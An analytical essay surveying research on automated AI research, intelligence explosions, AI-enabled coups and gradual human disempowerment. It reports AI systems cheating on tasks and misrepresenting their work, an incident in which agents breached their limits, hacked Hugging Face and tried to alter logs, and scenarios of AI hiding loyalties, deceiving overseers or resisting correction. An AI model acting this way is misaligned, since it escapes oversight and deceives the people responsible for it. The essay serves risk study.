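Chan and colleagues name four frictions: diminishing returns (already part of *r*), shortages of computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that simply take time.

Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train the finished model. Final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues in work discussed below. A million automated researchers would be of limited use if most were waiting for computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well research labour can replace computing power, which economists call the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is zero, more of one is useless without more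 of the other. The higher the elasticity, the more easily either can make up for a shortage of the other.

Whitfill and Wu obtained opposite answers from two economic models. In their baseline model, labour replaced computing power easily, so a shortage of machines need not stop the loop. The second model took into account that frontier experiments grow along with the AI models being developed. In that model, the elasticity of substitution was close to zero, meaning that labour could hardly replace computing power and a shortage could stop the loop. More efficient software does not by itself solve this problem. Doubling efficiency halves the computing power needed for a given experiment, but it also lets companies train AI models that are effectively twice as large, and experiments must then double in size to remain informative. The answer depends on whether small experiments can predict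 what will work in large AI models. Researchers already make some predictions of this kind, and automated researchers might get better at it, but Whitfill and Wu had too little data to tell which economic model is right.

Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. Companies have responded by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether their answers were correct, which works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. AI research suits this method fairly well, because an agent can change a program, run it and see whether it got faster. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and costly experiment.

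As AI speeds up the rest of research, the tasks it can't do increasingly limit the overall pace. If AI finished nine-tenths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be only ten times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, the share left to people has to keep shrinking. Chan and colleagues have only indirect evidence that it could shrink fast enough. They cite a 2026 paper by Davidson and co-authors on "innovation networks", in which several kinds of research feed each other, such as software and chip design. The paper finds that automating both fast enough could, in principle, set off an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate.

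Two loops can be self-sustaining together even when neither is alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6% and chip research by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in chips speeds up chip research by 0.6% and software research by 0.5%. Either loop alone would die out, since 0.6 is below 1. But if software and chips both improve by 1%, research on each speeds up by 1.1%, and progress accelerates. Davidson and co-authors extend this to the wider economy, where better AI earns money that pays for more chips. These wider loops are harder to exhaust than the software loop, but they are slower because factories take time to build.

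The last friction is training time. A leading model can take three months or more to train, and a larger workforce does not necessarily shorten that. Companies can avoid some of the delay by improving a model after its initial training, or by making training more efficient so that a model needs less of it to reach the same level of ability. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how much either method would reduce the delay. The 17-month calculation leaves out training time, even though its later doublings take less than a month each. Those doublings would have to come mostly from improvements that don't require a full training run, or from training runs much shorter than current ones.

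### How strong the loop is now

AI companies already report automating a great deal of their work. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of Chan and colleagues' paper, says OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Google says it uses AI in almost all its programming and technical design work, "to different degrees depending on the task".

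These figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check most of them. Anthropic calculated the 26% by sorting its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighting each by the staff time spent on it and rating how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli points out that the company published only the totals. The share of work automated is also different from the speed of progress. If AI did 26% of the work without taking any staff time and people moved to the remaining 74%, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, but this leaves out the help AI gives people with the rest. The amount of code is an even weaker measure of progress, because a company can produce far more code without having better ideas.

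The systems still fail in ways that matter for research. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 can't solve some of the company's research debugging problems that experienced researchers finish in hours or days. But METR's time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024, and if that continued, AI would complete projects that take people several months by mid-2028. Ord cautions that even an AI with an infinite time horizon, which would never fail at the kind of task in METR's test, might still be unable to learn from a few examples or come up with an original idea.

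*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the loop can already sustain itself without more people or computing power. It estimates that the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for the overall ability of AI models, raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is roughly the difference between two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

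Cunningham and colleagues then compared this threshold with progress since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet along with a tool that lets its models write and run code. There was no conclusive evidence at the time that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in 2026 Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, since staff were judging their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains between 1.4-fold and twofold.

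The best available reading is that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but this depends on rough estimates. The 15% threshold assumes that software efficiency and research inputs each triple every year. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the other assumptions unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, and a gain of 9% would exceed it. But research inputs may also be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would mean that each unit of research achieves less and the threshold is higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

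The benefit per point is probably rising as well. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. Chan and colleagues therefore think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues describe how the loop might cross it only temporarily. AI may be best at improving the parts of a system that are easy to test, and some of these have limited room for improvement. For example, if the code that runs a model on its chips is 50% efficient, it can only become twice as efficient. Progress would speed up until those parts were nearly perfect, then slow down again because further gains would depend on the parts AI couldn't improve.

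Forecasters disagree about how likely an acceleration is. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert estimate was a 20% chance that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, gave it 8%. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help would exist by the end of 2028. His forecast is compatible with the others, because a system could build its successor without building it any faster than people would have.

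A weak loop would not rule out superintelligence. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) count a system as superintelligent only if it outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. One route they describe from AGI to that level is to keep adding computing power and data and building larger models, as companies have done for over a decade. Another is to have many AI systems work as a group that is more intelligent than any of its members. They also think it unclear whether current methods can lead to AGI at all. If the loop is weak, superintelligence may come later, which would give people more time to prepare.

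### From faster research to lost control

Even an *r* well above 1 would mean only that AI progress speeds up. People could still correct or stop the results unless several other things were true.

The acceleration would have to reach the abilities that give a system or its owner power over people. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to speed up in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics and programming, than across the board. A system could become very good at making its own training cheaper without getting better at running a ministry or persuading voters. But breaking into computer systems is largely a programming task, so a system that excels at it could do serious harm while remaining mediocre at most other things.

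These abilities would also have to affect the world outside the company's computers. If a superintelligent system designed a new kind of factory, the company would still have to build it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that scientific experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the spread of new technology even if AI became generally superhuman.

For humanity to lose control, either the systems would then have to escape correction, or a small group would have to use them to escape correction by everyone else. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the research, they lose both the opportunity and the expertise to notice mistakes, and a misaligned system could then tamper with the training of its successors. They cite an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents communicated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised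 access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. The incident shows that agents can coordinate outside the limits their developers set, but not that they could prevent developers from shutting them down. A small group could escape correction even if the systems worked as intended. If progress is ten times as fast, a company or state that is six months ahead has a lead equivalent to five years at the old pace, and its rivals may no longer be able to restrain it.

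Finally, people would have to fail to stop the loop while they still could. It runs on large data centres, which companies can shut down and governments can inspect, and faster AI research could also speed up work on keeping AI under control. But a company that pauses risks falling behind its competitors, and outsiders may not know that the loop has started, since companies use new systems internally before releasing them. For this reason, Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare in advance the powers they would need to intervene. If AI advanced at ten times the present pace, then during the three months a government might take to decide whether to intervene, systems would improve as much as they now do in two and a half years.

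## Whether humanity has collective control to lose

The third premise of the tipping-point argument, that AI will take away people's collective control over their future, assumes that they have some now. Several scholars of technology have doubted that they do. If people have no such control, AI could still do great harm, but it could not take that control away, and there would be little point in calling on humanity to act in time.

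### Control of machines and control of the future

Most official definitions are about controlling machines. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it if it behaves in unwanted ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly describes people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025).

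Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them, which does not always require control of the machine. An airline passenger can't fly the plane, but she decides where to go and usually gets there. Their definition excludes goals that would come about anyway, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise. To be in control, people must be able to change their goals, notice what is happening, decide what to do about it and act on the decision. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of their organisation must not work against each other.

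Humanity has no central authority or agreed list of objectives. Its goals emerge from culture, markets and the competition between ideas. Chin and colleagues therefore define control at this scale as "humanity's collective capacity to set and reset goals that determine what future it inhabits". They give the example of the ozone layer, which began to recover after scientists noticed it was thinning and governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible. Humanity also benefits from having many institutions that fail for unrelated reasons, because they seldom all make the same mistake. Chin and colleagues worry that AI is reducing this variety. By one estimate they cite, three companies supplied 88% of the market for business access to language models in late 2025.

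The 2025 safety report describes active and passive loss of control. In the active form, AI systems could undermine oversight by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. The usual worry is that developers will cause this by accident, but someone could also do it deliberately by ordering a capable system to resist interference and ignore all later orders. In the passive form, people may stop overseeing AI's decisions because the systems are too fast or opaque to follow, because they trust the systems, or because rivals who skip the checks would get ahead.

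The 2025 report counted as loss of control only cases with "no clear path to regaining control". In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues also count cases where the cost of regaining control would be extreme. If people could regain control only by shutting down data centres that every hospital and power grid relied on, the path would be clear but ruinous, so only the newer definition would cover the case. The 2026 edition also deals with passive loss of control in a footnote, and refers readers to a section on personal autonomy for similar scenarios.

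Other researchers have also focused on active loss. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers only AI that seeks power, on the grounds that it is harder to recover from a system that resists correction than from one that is only unpredictable. But other people can also resist correction, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

### The objection that nobody was ever in control

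The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued in *The Technological Society* (published in French in 1954) that technology follows its own logic. He wrote about "technique", meaning any method designed rationally for efficiency, including advertising and office routines as well as machines. He thought that once people can measure which of two methods works better, nobody really chooses between them, and the person in charge merely records the result. He also thought that each technique creates problems that require more techniques, so the whole keeps growing without anyone directing it.

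But which method works better depends on what people want from it. A hospital choosing between a fast diagnostic program and a slower one that explains its answers must first decide whether it values speed or explanation more. Ellul could reply that a society shaped by technique will always value speed more, but then it is hard to see what evidence would count against his claim.

The American political theorist Langdon Winner made a more modest claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). Societies drift, he thought, because people make many separate technical choices for narrow reasons, and the choices combine in ways nobody foresaw or approved. For example, engineers widen a road, a supermarket moves to the edge of town, and two schools merge. Each decision is sensible, but together they leave nobody in the town able to manage without a car, a result nobody voted for. Winner added that people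 tend to adjust their aims to suit the systems they already have. He suggested disconnecting some systems for a while to find out what had come to depend on them, so he evidently believed people could regain some control by paying attention.

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, thought that how much control people have over a technological system depends on its age. Inventors, investors and politicians can shape a young system fairly easily. As it grows, it acquires factories, specialised engineers, laws and debts, and many people come to depend on it continuing in the same direction. Hughes called this momentum. In one of his cases, the German chemical company BASF learned to make ammonia at high pressure before the First World War. After the war, it looked for new uses for its high-pressure plants and engineers, first in making methanol and then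 petrol from coal.

If Ellul is right, people have no control to lose. Winner's account implies that they lose it through inattention. Hughes's account supports the tipping-point argument, because if people have the most control over a system while it is young, those who want to shape AI should act soon.

Watson and Brezovec make a recent version of the objection in 2025 work that Chin and colleagues discuss. They hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it, and that control is a fantasy. They recommend watching how a system works and shaping the conditions around it. Chin and colleagues reply that this is very close to what they mean by control, so the dispute is partly about words. They add that without a word like "control", nobody could describe the difference between a government that can steer its economy and one that can't.

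### How competition selects technologies

Ellul did not explain very precisely what would force people to adopt the more efficient method. In 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed an answer called "military–economic adaptationism". Groups may adopt or reject a technology for many reasons, but those whose choices make them richer or stronger in war gain ground, and the others must copy them or lose resources to them. Nobody has to intend this result. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and runs a podcast, Dafoe answered the old saying that technology merely opens a door by saying that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

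Competitive pressure depends on how big the advantage is and how long it lasts. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one adopts AI and grows by 3% a year while the other refuses and grows by 1%. After ten years the first is about 22% richer, a gap the second might well accept. After fifty years the first is about 2.7 times as rich. If AI raised the first country's growth to 20% a year, it would be more than five times as rich after ten years, and the second country would find it much harder to keep refusing.

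In Dafoe's account, people still have some choice over technology. He thinks both sides of the debate about technology can be right, depending mainly on the scale they consider. Over a century, competition may ensure that every great power has railways, but people still decide who owns them and where they run. Competition also can't select between options that perform equally well. If safe AI is about as useful as dangerous AI, companies can build the safe kind without falling behind, but if safety is expensive, those that pay for it will lose ground. Research that makes safety cheaper therefore gives people more choice. Rivals can also agree to keep a technology out of their competition, as they have sometimes done, but each needs a way to check that the others comply.

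### Who "we" are

Another objection is that although people can steer technology, humanity can't, because there is no "we" to do the steering. People want incompatible things, and even when each person's wishes are clear, they may not add up to a collective wish. The Marquis de Condorcet found in the eighteenth century that majority preferences can be circular. Suppose a third of the world's people most want to stop developing AI, then to regulate it, then to race ahead without restrictions. Another third want regulation most, then a race, then a stop. The last third want a race most, but they dislike half-measures and would rather stop than regulate. Two-thirds of people then prefer stopping to regulating, two-thirds prefer regulating to racing, and two-thirds prefer racing to stopping. Whichever policy humanity followed, a majority would prefer one of the others.

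Talk of "our" control also hides how unequally that control is shared. A farmer in a dictatorship has had almost no say over AI, while the heads of a few companies have had a great deal. Chin and colleagues accept that control is always relative, and that anyone making a claim about it must specify who has it and over what.

However, humanity can have collective control without having a single will. One test is whether the outcome would change if enough people changed their minds. If a tenth of the people in the example switched from wanting a race to wanting regulation, governments that answer to voters would probably behave differently, while governments that nobody could influence would not. By this test, humanity has some collective control, though much less than the word "we" suggests.

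### Why institutions answer to people

The usual reply to all these objections is that control comes in degrees, so people can lose some of it even if they never had much. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts this view with earlier work on AI safety, which mostly treated loss of control as a single event. But on this view, small losses of control are everywhere. The paper notes that a chatbot getting round one of its restrictions would technically count. Chin and colleagues count missing a train as a loss of control, and conclude that what matters is whether people can recover from a failure.

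The reply also needs an explanation of why people have any control over powerful institutions. One explanation is that governments need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders, and people can refuse. In its notes to an interview with the researcher Tom Davidson, 80,000 Hours says that industrial countries needed educated citizens to use new technology and stay competitive, which helped democracy to flourish. AGI might reverse this. If this account is right, ordinary people owe some of their power to the competition that Dafoe describes, and they could lose it through the same competition once educated citizens no longer give a country an advantage.

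Suppose everyone in a country stops work for a month. If production depends entirely on their labour, the government loses about a month's tax revenue. If machines can produce nine-tenths as much without them, it loses about three days' worth.

Oil states offer a rough test of this explanation, because a government funded by oil needs less money from its citizens. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that states that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over a much longer period and in 2011 found no sign that oil made them more autocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive when a government needs its citizens' money less, but Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials.

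Even the influence of retired people, who have no labour to withhold, depends on other people's ability to refuse an order. Governments court retired people because they vote, but votes decide who governs only if soldiers and officials respect the result.

AI could also change what people consent to. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. Politicians and newspapers have always tried to influence voters, so this doesn't show that people's goals are no longer their own. But if a few companies' systems filter most of what people read, public opinion becomes a weaker check on those companies.

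This reply preserves a weaker version of the third premise, that people have partial and unequal control, that some of it depends on others needing them, and that AI could remove that need. But the tipping-point argument requires people to have enough control to act on the warning, yet not so much that they could stop AI when it became dangerous. The reply also does not establish a threshold, since people's bargaining power might shrink a little every year.

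### Three futures with the same technology

Suppose AI systems can do nearly all the work of the economy, the army and the civil service better than people can. In one future, the systems are misaligned, run the world and resist every attempt to correct them. In another, they obey a small group that rules everyone else. In a third, they obey thousands of separate companies and governments. Each owner keeps handing over more decisions because its rivals do, and any owner that stopped alone would fall behind.

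*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson et al., 2025) describes how the second future could come about. A coup has always needed the help of many people, including soldiers to seize buildings and officials to keep the government running, and any of them may refuse. AI that could do these jobs would remove that obstacle. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal only to him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup, break into computers and design weapons. To prevent this, the paper recommends training AI to refuse to help with coups, testing it for secret loyalties and giving several institutions access to the most capable systems.

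This scenario doesn't require misaligned AI, because the plotters need systems that obey them. It does require armies and ministries to let AI replace people without setting up independent checks. The plotters would also have too few people to check the systems, so they would have to trust them. If the systems turned out to be misaligned, they could take control from the plotters, turning the second future into the first.

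The definitions disagree about which of these futures involve a loss of control:

| What people lose | Misaligned AI rules | A small group rules through obedient AI | Nobody steers the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone's control over the AI systems (active loss) | Yes | No | No |
| Oversight of decisions they have handed to AI (passive loss) | Possibly, if this is how the AI gained power | Not if the group still checks its systems | Yes, where owners have stopped checking |
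| The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes | No | No, though shutting it down may ruin the owner |
| Humanity's capacity to set and reset its goals | Yes | Yes | Yes, if people can't agree to change course together |

Only the last definition can cover all three futures. Under either of the definitions about machines, a successful AI-enabled coup would not count as a loss of control, because the systems would be doing exactly what their owners wanted. Making AI obedient would prevent the first future, but it would make the second easier to bring about and would not stop the competition in the third.

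The third future is the hardest to judge because it resembles the present, in which companies and states compete and nobody directs the whole. It would count as a loss only if people could do less to change course than they can now. Today, people who want their country to withdraw from a contest can vote, strike or refuse to fight, and its leaders depend on enough of them that they have to take notice. Leaders in the third future would no longer need these people, so they could ignore them.

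The third future may also be the easiest to leave, because the systems would still obey their owners, and the owners could stop if they all agreed to. Sweden's drivers could switch from the left side of the road to the right overnight because one government gave the order and nobody gained by staying on the left. But no government could order owners all over the world to stop, and an owner who secretly kept going would gain a great deal.

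## Growing dependence on AI as a self-reinforcing loop

In the slow version of the tipping-point argument, competing companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI until people have little influence left. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops this argument in detail. Parts of it go back to a blog post by Paul Christiano, a researcher who works on getting AI to do what people intend.

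In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano observed that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can test which messages win votes for a candidate, but it can't test in the same way whether her election would lead to the society the voters want. AI makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expected society to get better at hitting measurable targets while losing the things the targets stood for. A police force might use AI to reduce complaints, at first by preventing crime and eventually by suppressing the complaints. Investors would own increasingly profitable companies, but when they tried to use the profits to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into thinking they had succeeded. People would correct such failures until the corrections themselves became too complicated to make without AI.

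Christiano also thought that some systems might come to seek influence. They could behave well for years, because this would help them gain influence, and then stop during a war or a natural disaster, when people could not recover from many failures at once. Or, without any visible disaster, military leaders might one day find that the automated forces ignored their orders.

The post described what happens if people fail to align AI. In the comments, Christiano said his median expectation was that they would align it well enough to avoid catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every AI system did what its designers intended.

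### Six claims about why society serves people

Kulveit and colleagues use the word "aligned" for whole societies as well as for AI. An economy or a government is aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and other large societal systems mostly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems aligned partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
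3. If the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make failures in the others worse.
6. If they all drift far enough, people will be unable to command resources or influence events, and may eventually be unable to keep themselves alive.

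Most of the argument depends on the second claim, which takes the earlier point that governments answer to people because they need them and extends it to the economy and culture. A boycott, for example, hurts a company only while its customers have wages to spend. The claim is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has ever seen a society that could do without human participation. Oil states come closest, but studies of them disagree.

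### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. A café sells coffee because people can pay for it, and most of them can pay because an employer needs their work. If AI did the work instead, the money would go mainly to whoever owned the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why firms would hand over more than routine tasks to AI. AI systems don't get tired, and a company can copy them for the cost of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but not for AI. A firm that insisted on having people check every decision would fall behind rivals that didn't. The loop can start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over accounting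 by the time they qualify, fewer will study it, and firms that can't find accountants will turn to AI sooner.

Wages would be a poor warning sign. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues base on simulations by Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and collapse before AI can do every task. People could also get richer while losing influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew twentyfold, they would live better, but their share of the economy would fall to a tenth of what it had been, and most firms would produce for other firms run by AI. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run firms would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggled to afford necessities.

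Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them, which limits how harmful beliefs can become. Kulveit and colleagues worry that this limit will weaken once AI systems write, recommend and read much of what circulates. Their early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, another company's model, will produce the same character after a few lines of prompting. The case shows that a pattern can survive because machines reproduce it easily, but it is weak evidence that culture can survive without people, since Sydney first spread because people found it fascinating.

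People might welcome much of this change. AI companions can offer more patience and affection than most people get from each other, and AI can tailor stories and songs to each listener. Human culture might even flourish while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, which produce elaborate art and reach wider audiences than before but remain marginal in the countries around them.

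As the previous section described, governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments also depend on people to interpret the law. Officials and judges now do this with some discretion, and citizens can roughly follow what the rules require. If AI drafted and interpreted legislation, the law might become so complex that people would need AI to deal with it. Governments would have reasons to accept this, because AI officials would work quickly, take no bribes and build no power bases of their own. They would also fear falling behind states that had automated more.

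Each of these changes reduces the need for people elsewhere. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to lobby against rules that require human staff, and to run advertising that makes reliance on AI seem normal. A government that taxes the company's profits needs less from workers, so it loses less by ignoring them. As people get used to AI as a friend or adviser, they may object less when it replaces a teacher or an official.

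Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy system to restrain an unhealthy one often just moves the problem. If the government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If the government protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. If voters get more direct control over the government, whoever can manipulate voters gains more control too. These are real drawbacks, but Kulveit and colleagues do not show that they outweigh the benefits. People who receive an income from the state are still in a better position to resist it than people with no income.

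The argument also has no equivalent of *r*, the number that determines whether automated AI research would speed itself up. Nobody knows whether each round of delegation causes a bigger or a smaller one. Kulveit and colleagues list as a research question the thresholds beyond which human influence would be critically compromised, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that defines it clearly. Kulveit and colleagues also quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave his personal estimate of a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, with most of the danger between 2030 and 2040.

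### Ten firms that stop checking their AI

An invented example shows how such a loop could tip and how hard it might be to undo. Ten firms use AI to make decisions, which people at each firm review. Review is worth 2 a year to a firm because it catches expensive mistakes. But review is slow, so a firm that keeps it must cut prices to hold on to its customers, which costs the firm 0.5 for every rival that has dropped review. A firm without review gets 0.

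| Rivals that have dropped review | Result for a firm that keeps it | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Keeps it |
| 3 | 0.5 | Keeps it |
| 4 | 0 | Breaks even and stays as it is |
| 5 | −0.5 | Drops it |
| 9 | −2.5 | Drops it |

If three firms drop review during a bad year, each of them would gain by bringing it back, so the industry recovers. If five drop it, the other five start losing money on review and drop it as well. Once all ten have dropped it, a firm that brought review back alone would gain 2 and lose 4.5.

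No firm can restore review alone, but if all ten restore it together, each is better off by 2. Not all of them have to agree at first. If seven firms restored review at the same time, only three rivals would be without it, so each of the seven would gain 0.5. The last three would then gain by following them. Afterwards no firm would want to drop review alone, since that would leave it worse off by 2.

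This good result depends on where the lost money goes. In the example, customers get it through lower prices. Suppose instead that each firm without review takes 0.5 of business from each firm that still has it. A firm that drops review then gives up 2, but for each of its nine rivals it either wins 0.5 or stops losing 0.5, so it gains 2.5 overall whatever the others do. This version has no threshold, because even the first firm drops review without a push. All ten would still be better off with review, but an agreement to restore it would last only if someone could catch firms that broke it.

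Going back also gets harder if the people who know how to do the work disappear. Suppose the reviewers retire and training new ones costs each firm 10. If returning to review gains each firm 2 a year, it would take five years to recover that cost, and managers who wanted quicker results would refuse. This is a form of hysteresis, since an agreement that would easily have kept review in place is no longer enough to restore it. If nobody were left to train reviewers, an agreement would not help.

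### When dependence is irreversible

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar loop in *Superintelligence Strategy*. AI first writes emails, then runs departments and supply chains, and soon business moves so fast that only more AI can keep up. The paper calls the last stage "irreversible entanglement", when nobody can remove AI from essential infrastructure and markets without risking collapse, and people have lost the skills to take over. The same pressure applies to armies, because a country that gave up automated defences would be at the mercy of those that kept them.

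Hendrycks and colleagues compare dependence on AI with dependence on power grids, which nobody can shut off without doing immense harm. But people can depend on something and still control it. A country that can't do without its grid still decides who runs it and which power stations feed it. Their point about armies shows only that no country can pull out on its own, just as no single firm can in the example. Lost skills are better evidence that the dependence is irreversible, though people can relearn many skills if they have time and someone to teach them.

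Christiano gave a stronger reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He said that once people had delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, they would have no other way of getting it done. The AI workforce could also stop them from reversing the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world would by then be an AI that didn't want to go back. That would make the change fully irreversible, but only if the AI workers resisted the people they work for, since obedient ones would help undo it when told to. The slow version's best case for irreversibility therefore depends on misaligned AI, an assumption taken from other versions of the argument.

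Without that assumption, the argument's defenders have to show that the people who still give the orders would never agree to go back, or would no longer know how. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the requirement more generally, saying that surviving humans are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either.

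### Whether aligned AI could protect people's influence

The researcher Carl Shulman objected in a comment on Christiano's post that if AI does what people want, they could ask it to warn them when they are losing influence and to help them get it back. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI and to undo things like the manipulation of social media users for clicks. If they could no longer do that, he thought, they would soon lose nearly all control. He therefore expected things to go very well or very badly, without a long stage in between.

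In his replies, Christiano conceded some of this. He agreed that the stage he had described might look brief to an onlooker and that a takeover could follow within perhaps a year, because he expected AI to be advancing extremely fast by then. He had focused on that stage because he thought it held the last chances to avoid disaster. But with such a short timeline, his post gives little support to the idea of a decline lasting decades.

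The remedies Kulveit and colleagues propose include AI delegates that would faithfully represent people's interests while keeping up with the competition. But they do not think aligning AI is enough, because each system could follow its instructions while the society around it drifted. If each of the ten firms asked an honest AI adviser how to make the most money, for example, every adviser would correctly recommend dropping review once five rivals had dropped it. If the firms instead asked their advisers to negotiate with one another, the advisers could quickly find the seven firms needed to restore review. Aligned AI would help most where people told it to cooperate across company and national borders, but competitors have the least reason to give that instruction when cheating is profitable.

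Another objection is that however much of the work AI did, people would still own the companies and vote in elections, so they could dismiss boards and remove governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply with an example from Beren Millidge, who pointed out in 2025 that English landowners began the Industrial Revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. The landowners held the old sources of wealth, and new sources grew faster.

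The landowner example answers the objection less well than it seems to, because the landowners lost power to other people and owned land, whereas shareholders in AI companies would own the part of the economy that was growing. The example is a better warning to people whose wealth is in a house or a pension, or who have no wealth. Christiano's scenarios are a more serious reply, since owners and ministers who depend on AI for all their information may be unable to tell whether their wishes have been carried out. But this again assumes that the AI advisers mislead them, and legal rights are worth much more if the advisers are honest.

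Voters could also use their power early, by requiring human oversight of important decisions or by taxing AI companies to pay for human work. Kulveit and colleagues favour such measures but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to evade it. And if a country gives up the benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may be those of countries that kept them.

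### Resistance and uneven adoption

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He accepts that they improve on stories about a sudden takeover because they include the economy, politics and culture. But he says they contain only positive feedback, which makes the danger worse, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow it.

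Much of that negative feedback would depend on how people interpret what is happening to them. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it is failing and withdraw their money. Similarly, people may respond to AI based on what they expect it to do, long before it does it. Some will organise, as workers have before. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and in 2023 the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI in film and television. Jedlička imagines future societies split between people who depend on AI for their living and people who have lost work or freedom to it, with open conflict between them.

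He also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, China's Communist Party can restrict how companies use AI, and the United States has largely relied on voluntary measures. These differences make it harder to believe in the "global and permanent" disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

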